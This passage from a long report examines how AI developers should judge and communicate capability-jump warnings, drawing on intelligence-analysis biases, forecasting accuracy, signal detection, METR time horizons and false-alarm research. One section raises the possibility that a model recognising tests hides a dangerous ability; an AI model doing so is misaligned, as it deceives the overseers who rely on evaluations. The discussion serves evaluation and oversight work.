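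Bar-Joseph later extended the argument to national leaders in a book with the political scientist Rose McDermott. Reviewers in a roundtable hosted by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, generally praised the book for comparing a failure and a success within the same war. One of them, Dahl, questioned how well the cases supported the book's claims about leaders learning from surprise.

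An organisation can create a need for closure even in people who tolerate doubt well. Heuer notes that demand for an interpretation is greatest in the two or three days after an event, before much of the evidence is available. A fixed launch date puts the same pressure on a developer's testers.

### Bending judgement to suit superiors

Analysts may also shade their conclusions towards what their superiors want to hear, even when no one orders them to. In 2005, the presidential commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons reported finding no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements, but it said they had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism about the accepted view.

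Heuer doubts that people generally tend to see what they want to see, and thinks expectations explain most of the evidence for such a tendency. But he accepts that once analysts have put a judgement in writing, they and their organisation have an interest in defending it. A developer's safety team is in that position once it has told executives that a model is safe to launch.

Honest testers can bias results by checking bad news more carefully than good news, even though each extra check looks like good scientific practice. Suppose a test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether or not a model has a dangerous ability. The testers accept a reassuring result at once, but repeat an alarming one and believe it only if the second run gives the same result. If errors in the two runs are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1), but the chance of missing a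 real danger rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

### How accurate are professional forecasts?

A large study of real intelligence forecasts found that analysts were underconfident, whereas many laboratory studies find that people are overconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the unit later judged whether each event had happened.

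In 94% of their forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability the analyst gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240 on these questions.

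The analysts' calibration was good but imperfect. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. The analysts' probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points away from the true frequencies, mainly because the analysts were underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes examined a larger set of forecasts expressed in words and again found that the analysts were well calibrated but underconfident. They found no sign that the analysts did well mainly because the questions were easy.

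Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts without that pressure. It also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear, though a rough attempt to include them raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

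These results are less reassuring about surprises. About 90 forecasts were on the wrong side of even odds, and an average gives each of them equal weight, whether it concerned a minor reshuffle or a war. A unit could score this well and still miss the event that mattered most. If the safety staff who write capability warnings are similarly underconfident, they will understate a danger most when it is serious and hard to assess, and an official who takes their words at face value will do too little.

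### Experts on AI and virology

Forecasts about AI have had larger errors, in both directions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Among other things, they predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix practical problems in virus experiments. Human experts answered only 21.1% of the test's text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

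Most participants thought that AI would not match the best team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare AI models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants were wrong by more than five years.

The experts made this mistake about an ability they considered dangerous. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. An official who had asked this panel for advice would have heard that the ability could multiply the risk by five and that there were years left to prepare.

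A second survey found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The table gives the median prediction of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| Who predicted | With the internet only | With AI and the internet |
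|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but were the least accurate. They may have assumed that novices would find routine laboratory work as manageable as they do, which would be a form of mirror-imaging. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

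The surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. The second group may have overcorrected, because models had by then beaten experts on the written test. A general rule such as "experts underestimate AI" would have improved the first forecasts but worsened the second. Officials should therefore ask whether an expert is predicting a test score or a real-world result.

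### Weak tests and inflated claims

Expectations also affect how hard a developer looks for a dangerous ability. A team that expects a modest improvement may give a model only a few attempts, basic tools and little computing power, and stop when it fails. The failure then seems to confirm the expectation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy may partly reflect such choices.

The opposite bias is also possible. Heuer notes that working out a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Staff who spend months devising attacks with their own model may overrate both the model and the danger, even if they don't want to promote the model. Both points are inferences from general psychology, not measurements of AI companies, so they cannot show which error is more common.

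A negative result is harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. Heuer observes that analysts often dismiss the possibility of deception because they see no evidence of it, although a well-planned deception would leave little evidence. He advises them to keep the possibility open until they have searched systematically for evidence. Taken too far, this advice leads to the mistake analysts made over Iraq. A developer can avoid both mistakes by deciding before the search which results would count against the idea that a model is hiding an ability.

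### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer's best-known remedy is analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every plausible explanation, compare them with the evidence in a table, and look for evidence that disproves each one. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help in choosing between them. Analysts then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it and record what future findings would change their minds.

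If a new model scores far above expectations on a hacking test, it may have gained a real ability, seen the answers during training, exploited a bug in the test or benefited from a configuration mistake. The score alone cannot show which explanation is right. If the model also succeeds on a new network that a different team built after the model's training ended, leaked answers and a fault in the original test both become very unlikely explanations.

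Experiments have given the method little support, though it is sensible in theory. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an existing view, but only among people without professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities. Half had been trained in the method and used it. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final answers were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61%.

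Both experiments were small and used artificial problems. They did not test whether the method helps a team think of explanations it would otherwise miss, which may be its main value when a test score is surprising. Developers have good reason to use the table to list explanations, but not to trust a conclusion more because it came from the table.

### Devil's advocates and outside review

A devil's advocate has the job of arguing against the prevailing view. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to do this after the 1973 war and still had one in October 2023, when Hamas's attack took the agency by surprise. That failure fits Betts's concern that such objections become a formality, though one failure does not prove that the unit was useless. A devil's advocate in an AI company would probably have more influence if they could order another test, rather than only write a dissenting memo.

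Outside reviewers have less invested in the accepted view, and Heuer's account suggests that a newcomer can sometimes see what specialists miss. The AI surveys give mixed support for this. Superforecasters came closer than virologists on the laboratory trial, but in the earlier survey most participants, including generalists, were wrong by years. Review by managers and colleagues may have improved the Canadian forecasts, but Mandel and Barnes could not separate its effect from the analysts' own skill. The best argument for outside review of AI is that reviewers can run their own tests. If they only read the developer's report, they may anchor on its conclusion.

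### Scoring forecasts

Keeping score has better evidence behind it than the other remedies, partly because it reveals which way a group tends to err. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of the Canadian analysts' underconfidence by making the analysts' probabilities more extreme, such as by changing 75% to 90%. This reduced the typical gap from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. They also warned other organisations not to copy it without studying their own errors, and noted that readers who already adjust for a cautious source could correct twice.

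In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. Forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, and training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point. These results differ from the Canadian ones, which is another reason for each group to measure its own bias.

Before every major test, developers could ask their staff, the outside testers and the officials who would receive a warning to each write down the score they expect and an interval they think has, say, a 90% chance of containing the actual score. A score above everyone's interval would be good evidence of a capability jump, and nobody could later say they had expected it. For Zero Energy, a dated forecast would have shown how much longer UK AISI had expected the range to hold.

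Forecasters get faster feedback from AI tests than from world politics, so a group could learn its usual bias within months. But capability jumps are rare, and a good record on ordinary models may not carry over to a model that makes one. The virology results also suggest that people can become good at predicting test scores but still be poor at predicting what those scores mean outside the test.

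## How strong should the evidence be before a developer warns?

Whether an uncertain test result justifies a warning depends on what the warning asks for. Fairly weak evidence can justify a private message asking an agency to run its own test, while a request to shut down services or delay a product needs much stronger evidence.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from wartime work on radar, separates the quality of a test from the decision threshold applied to its results. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that lead to a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

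Suppose models with a dangerous hacking ability average 70 on a test, and models without it average 50. Chance variation in individual scores is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table gives the error rates at different decision thresholds.

| Test | Developer warns above | Dangerous models that draw a warning | Harmless models that draw a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
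| One run | 50 | 98% | 50% |
| One run | 60 | 84% | 16% |
| One run | 70 | 50% | 2% |
| Average of four runs | 60 | 98% | 2% |

With a single run, raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but increases missed jumps, and lowering it does the opposite. Averaging four runs reduces both because it halves the random variation, but only if the errors in the runs are independent, which those caused by Zero Energy's configuration mistake were not.

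After a developer fails to warn of a real danger, officials may press it to warn more readily. It can do so immediately by lowering the amount of evidence it requires. Officials will then hear about more of the real dangers and receive more false alarms, but nobody will know more about the models. Learning more requires a better test, which takes money, staff time and sometimes months of work.

### Why most warnings could be false

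Even a good test gives mostly false alarms if real jumps are rare. Let *p* be the share of new models that make a dangerous jump, *h* the share of those models that the test flags, and *f* the share of all other models that it flags. The share of warnings that are true is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here are two invented warning rules, applied to 1,000 models of which 5% have made a dangerous jump.

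| | Lenient rule (*h* = 90%, *f* = 10%) | Strict rule (*h* = 70%, *f* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real jumps that draw a warning | 45 | 35 |
| Real jumps missed | 5 | 15 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 32% | 65% |

About two in three warnings under the lenient rule are false, although the test is right 90% of the time both for models with a jump and for models without one. This is because the test produces 95 false warnings from the 950 models without a jump and only 45 true warnings from the 50 models with one. Warnings under the strict rule are true twice as often, but the developer misses three times as many jumps.

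Nobody knows the real base rate of jumps. It probably can't stay high for long, because informed people would come to expect such improvements, which would then no longer count as jumps. But a developer can look for other evidence before it runs the test. If staff tested only models that had already done something surprising in ordinary use, and a fifth of those had really made a jump, 69% of warnings under the lenient rule would be true.

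A second test can help even more. Suppose another team runs an independent test with the same error rates as the lenient rule. If this test also indicates a jump, the probability of a real jump rises from 32% to 81%. If it does not, the probability falls back to the original 5%.

### When to act on a warning that is probably false

Meteorologists have a cost-loss rule for deciding when a frost forecast justifies protecting crops, and it also works for other warnings. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and *P* the probability that it is real. Acting always costs *C*, while doing nothing leads to an average loss of *PL*, so acting is cheaper on average when *P* is greater than *C*/*L*.

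Suppose a power company receives a warning of an attack that has a 32% chance of being true, and a successful attack would cost it $100 million. Checking its backups and bringing in extra security staff would cost $500,000 and prevent $10 million of the damage. The company should do this if the probability is above 5%, so it should act even though the warning is probably false. Disconnecting its control systems from outside networks would prevent the whole loss but cost $50 million in disruption. At 32%, this would cost more than it would save on average, but at 65% it is the better choice. Officials therefore have reason to prepare several responses of rising cost.

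A developer can use the same reasoning to choose a warning rule. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one adds 86 warnings per 1,000 models, of which only 10, or about 12%, are true. The lenient rule is therefore better if responding to a warning costs less than about 12% of the loss the response prevents when the warning is true.

People can easily misuse the rule by setting *L* to the total damage from an attack instead of the loss that the action would prevent. If nobody can repair the affected software in time, a warning to repair it prevents very little, even if the attack would be terrible. The rule can also seem to justify any action if the imagined disaster is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars would justify spending up to $1 million, and officials who heard a thousand such stories couldn't pay for them all. They should ask what evidence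 supports the probability, and whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere.

The rule works best when whoever bears the burden of acting would also suffer the loss from not acting. A developer may lose sales by warning, as OpenAI did when the government limited the launch of GPT-5.6, but the public would suffer most of the harm from a failure to warn. A company that considers only its own losses will demand more evidence than the public interest requires, unless it expects to gain from the attention. However, the harm from a false alarm includes any damage to trust in later warnings.

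### Measuring a jump in months

To use any of these rules, a developer needs a way to tell a jump from ordinary progress. The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon". *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it can complete on its own half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human professional. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵝ), where *H* is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

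*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate, which is that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A rise by a factor of *k* is therefore worth 3.6 × log₂*k* months of progress, so a fourfold rise, or two doublings, is worth about seven months. Some of this rise is expected because time passes between models. If a model arrives 2.5 months after its predecessor, the trend predicts a rise by a factor of 1.6, so a fourfold rise puts the model nearly five months ahead of the trend.

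The trend has become steeper. The table combines METR's latest figure with earlier ones from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

| Period | Doubling time | Usual time for a fourfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 14 months |
| 2024 | 185 days | 12 months |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 9 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7 months |

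A fourfold rise over seven months would have been a jump by 2024 standards, but is now ordinary progress. Even if it surprises nobody, governments have half as long to prepare for it as they would have had at the long-run pace. A developer that warns only about surprises would stay silent as expected progress made its models dangerous, so it also needs to warn when a model reaches a fixed danger level.

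### How much of a jump could be measurement error?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out only 2.5 months after it, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

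Opus 4.6 may have been a jump, but the measurement is too imprecise to tell. At the current pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would have grown from five hours to about eight. The estimate of 12 hours is well above that, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure could have been below the trend or several times above it.

The estimate also depended on how METR did the analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it roughly on trend. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspected that the model was just good at that type of work. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's recorded performance, but its estimated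 horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. An official who saw only the headline estimate would not know that it could change this much.

METR estimates that a single model's time horizon is usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. If the errors for two models were independent, the ratio between their horizons could be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. A fourfold rise in 2.5 months is about 2.5 times what the trend predicts, so measurement error could explain even that gap.

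The real uncertainty in a comparison is probably smaller, because both models attempt the same tasks. If METR overestimates how long a task takes people, it overrates every model that passes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. A systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger human testers, which could change the doubling time too.

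Equal multiples also don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Leading models passed the 2-to-30-minute range some time ago, so this weakens claims about past jumps more than claims about present ones. But a biology or hacking test could also have a range where difficulty barely rises, and its designers might not know where it is.

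### Weak tests and tests that models have outgrown

A test cannot reveal a jump if models already pass nearly everything in it. In March 2026, METR was using a set of about 230 tasks, with none longer than 30 hours and few close to that length. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon significantly. By April, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

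GPT-6 Astra's perfect score in Irregular's simulated network attacks was only slightly above its predecessor's, but the new model could not have scored higher, so its true gain could have been small or very large. When a score approaches the maximum, a developer should treat the size of the gain as unknown and find a harder test rather than report that little has changed.

Harder tests have their own uncertainty. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's March analysis suggested that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt by a person. Timing people on week-long tasks would be more accurate, but slow and expensive.

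Weak testing also causes misses, because a dangerous model then scores much like a harmless one. Such testing raises few false alarms, so it may look careful when it cannot detect danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that outsiders may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company does when assessing risk, and therefore calls for conservative tests. In its tests, the company tries to give models the kind of tools and computing power that later users are likely to give them.

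Better testing can also create a false jump. If a developer gives its new model better tools than the old one had, the difference in scores reflects the tools as well as the model. Running the old model again with the new tools separates the two effects. A gain from either may deserve a warning, but if most of it came from the tools, anyone with the older model could get much of the same ability by building similar tools.

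### Does the choice of metric create jumps?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then improved sharply. The paper called such abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

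Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two strict metrics that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden rise became a smooth curve.

If a model must get ten steps right in a row, improving its success rate on each step from 70% to 95% raises its chance of completing the whole task from about 3% to 60%. A test that records only complete successes can therefore show a sudden jump even when a test that counts correct steps shows steady progress.

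The leap can still be dangerous even though the curve is smooth. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has not broken into the network, so the jump from 3% to 60% is what matters to its owner. Partial credit also can't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, even with metrics that gave partial credit, models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain point.

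The dispute has since moved from the size of models to the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several broad measures clearly accelerated around 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived. It cautioned that the speed-up may be limited to areas such as programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that progress had been somewhat faster but had included no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased the scale of training.

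These findings are compatible because a broad measure such as the time horizon averages hundreds of tasks that models master at different times, so it can rise fairly smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. The evidence therefore supports warnings about particular abilities more than claims that AI as a whole has suddenly improved. Developers may also gain time by recording how many steps of an attack each model completes, since this could let them predict a sharp rise in complete attacks one or two models ahead.

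Other critics doubt that test scores reveal much about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. As Faisal reports, the real figures were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

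A constant gap between test results and performance at work would not matter much for detecting jumps, since a fourfold rise on the test would still mean a fourfold rise at work. A widening gap is a serious problem, because it suggests that gains on tests are not fully carrying over to work. But the projections are based partly on a general index of test scores, so the projection method may account for some of the gap. Hacking is also more like METR's tasks than most office work is, because an attacker can check immediately whether an attack worked. Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt a warning that AI is about to take over research, but a weaker reason to doubt a warning about AI finding software flaws.

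### Alert levels below the critical level

If a developer waits until a model has clearly reached a dangerous level, its warning may come too late. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by setting "alert thresholds" below its "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. An alert is meant to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment. The company then studies how close the model is and prepares a response. If progress becomes too fast for the existing safety buffer, it may test more often or move the alert threshold.

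A hypothetical example shows how large the buffer has to be. Suppose the critical level is a 40-hour time horizon on hacking tasks, and the company tests its models every three months. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. With another factor of two for measurement error, the alert should go off at about 11 hours. That protects the company from surprises between tests, but it gives no one outside the company time to prepare.

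If defenders need a further six months, the developer has to warn at about 3.5 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, a threshold of 8 hours would have been low enough. So as progress speeds up, a developer has to warn at a lower level of ability to give the same notice.

Such an early alert will often look like a false alarm. On the current trend, a model with a 3.5-hour horizon is about a year away from the critical level, and progress could slow before then. But a sudden jump would use up much of that year. If the next model had a horizon four times as long, at 14 hours, it would be only about five months from the critical level.

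In April 2026, Google DeepMind also added "Tracked Capability Levels", which mark significant but less severe risks. These currently cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from AI that can do AI research or act against its developers' intentions, but not yet hacking. The new levels give the company something to measure before a model becomes extremely dangerous, but the framework leaves a lot to the company's discretion. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from a critical level, it may respond to an alert by updating the threshold. It also says only that it may involve governments in its assessments "where appropriate". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new levels but criticised the reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

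Moving an alert threshold can be reasonable, since an early alert is supposed to go off before anyone is sure. But a company that raises the threshold after every alert will end up with no buffer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, takes a sensible middle position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to update them or replace the underlying metric. An outside body could more easily tell an honest correction from a convenient one if the company had to record its reasons for changing a threshold before it saw the next model's results.

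### Certainty or lead time?

In the autumn of 2026, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant overall. The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers.

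METR's best guess was that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. A year's progress would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four months at the high end. A government might do little about a speedup of 1.3 times but a great deal about a speedup of 3 times.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the estimate to bring forward its predictions for AI that can replace human researchers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were publishing quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. Publishing quickly was reasonable for a forecast, which does readers little harm if it proves wrong. Asking a government to halt AI research on the same evidence would have been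 much harder to justify.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence for policy should include prediction, simulation and adversarial testing, as well as observed harm. A prediction still needs a stated probability, or officials cannot weigh it against the downsides of acting.

A developer can sometimes warn early and update the warning as evidence arrives. Suppose that a first test leaves a 32% chance of a real jump, that an independent second test takes four weeks, and that defenders have ten weeks before wider release, the most they had with Mythos Preview. Waiting for the second result before warning would use up 40% of the lead time. The developer could instead tell the government about the first result immediately, including the probability and when the second result is due. The power company in the earlier example could then start checking its backups right away, and decide whether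 to disconnect its systems once the second result has raised the probability to 81% or lowered it to 5%.

A public warning that would help attackers needs stronger evidence than a private one, even when both describe the same test result. A developer can correct a confidential message to an agency four weeks later, but it cannot take back a public hint about which cipher is weak.

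## Do repeated warnings wear out their audience?

Repeated warnings can lose their audience, but the evidence that a few false alarms are enough to make people stop listening is weaker than many officials assume. "Warning fatigue" and "crying wolf" refer to at least three effects. People may distrust a source whose earlier warnings were false. They may stop noticing alarms because there are so many, even if most are true. Or they may tire of hearing about a danger they can do nothing about.

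In *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) surveyed Australians at risk from bushfires and found that their fatigue had five separate parts: low trust, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Each part needs its own remedy. For example, a more accurate capability test would help an official who distrusts the sender, but not one who gets two hundred accurate messages a day.

### Distrust after false alarms

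In the classic experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. In some versions, volunteers had three minutes and three successive warnings to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. If officials behave similarly, those who dismiss an early alert may not reconsider when a more urgent one follows. But fear in a laboratory is only a rough guide to what a government agency will do.

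Tornado warnings in the United States are a more realistic test, because about three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the warned area during the warned period. This false-alarm ratio can be high even if forecasters are good at their job, since a good detection method still gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare.

Four studies of these warnings reached different conclusions. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the country from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. These effects are large, but the study did not observe whether people in those areas had ignored warnings.

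In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) used a large regional survey to study how people perceive tornado warnings. Those who considered the warning system inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged the system's reputation.

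Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a real tornado warning what they had done in response. Their results imply that when a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. The researchers called this the first direct statistical evidence of its kind and urged interpreting it with significant caution.

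The largest survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), covered 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states and found that the local false-alarm ratio did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement with the earlier study, because the newer study's margins of error allow for a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each 10-point rise in the ratio, well short of the earlier 18%.

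Differences in method may explain more. Trainor and colleagues questioned people while their memories were fresh. Lim and colleagues relied on older memories, but they compared people within the same state, which removes many regional differences that could look like an effect of false alarms. The four studies suggest that false alarms can reduce people's response, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and may be close to zero in some places.

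### Official and perceived false alarms

People in the southeastern survey guessed that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false, but the true figure was about 87%. Their guesses did not correlate with the official ratio for their county. Trainor and colleagues found a similar gap. About 65% of their respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most lived in areas where more than half of warnings were false.

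One reason is that nobody tells the public when a warning was false, or why. People also define "false alarm" differently. About 35% of respondents in the 2015 study thought it meant an unjustified warning, and a few of them suspected deliberate lies. Another 7% thought of a broken siren or a test, and 2% said that false alarms did not exist. Someone who saw a violent storm without a tornado may think the warning was right, while the Weather Service counts it as false.

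People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the official numbers, so a perceived false-alarm ratio partly measures trust. It may also measure attention. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to protect themselves. These people may have followed warnings closely, which would lead them both to notice more false alarms and to take shelter more often.

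The official ratio could still affect people who do not know it. A family that has gone to the basement for nothing several times may stop going. Studies of official and perceived ratios measure different things, so they can give different answers and both be right.

Nobody keeps a public record of which capability warnings proved true, so governments have no official false-alarm rate for them. An official's sense of how often AI developers raise false alarms will depend mostly on memory, news coverage and general opinion of the companies.

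### An experiment with icy roads

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn directly varied the number of false alarms. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. A computer program advised most groups when to salt, using a different decision threshold for each group.

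The table's figures come from LeClerc's (2014) dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in full. A compliance score of 1.00 means the students followed the advice no more often than students without advice would have matched it by chance.

| Program advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Compliance score |
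|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 20% (the cheapest rule) | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 1.00 |

Students were less likely to follow the advice when it included the most false alarms. They were also less likely to follow it when it included the fewest, probably because it then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. So a developer that stays silent to protect its credibility can still lose it once people learn what the developer failed to report.

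The low score in the top row may not be due to fatigue. A program that advises salting on 56 nights out of 60 gives almost no information, so students had good reason to use their own judgement. The false-alarm ratio also varied only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment cannot show what happens when 5% or 95% of warnings are false.

Adding the probability of freezing to the advice worked much better than reducing false alarms. Among students given only the advice, moving from the 20% rule to the 30% rule saved an average of $16 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping the 20% rule and adding the probability saved $59 a night, and students also followed the advice more often.

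A stated probability may help because people otherwise respond badly to alarms that are sometimes false. In experiments that Lim and colleagues cite, people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Someone who does this would act on only about a third of the warnings from a source that is right a third of the time. They would ignore the rest even if acting takes so little effort that it is worth doing every time, as it is for the power company checking its backups in the earlier example.

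### Too many alarms

Hospitals show most clearly how people respond to many alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They checked a sample of about 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

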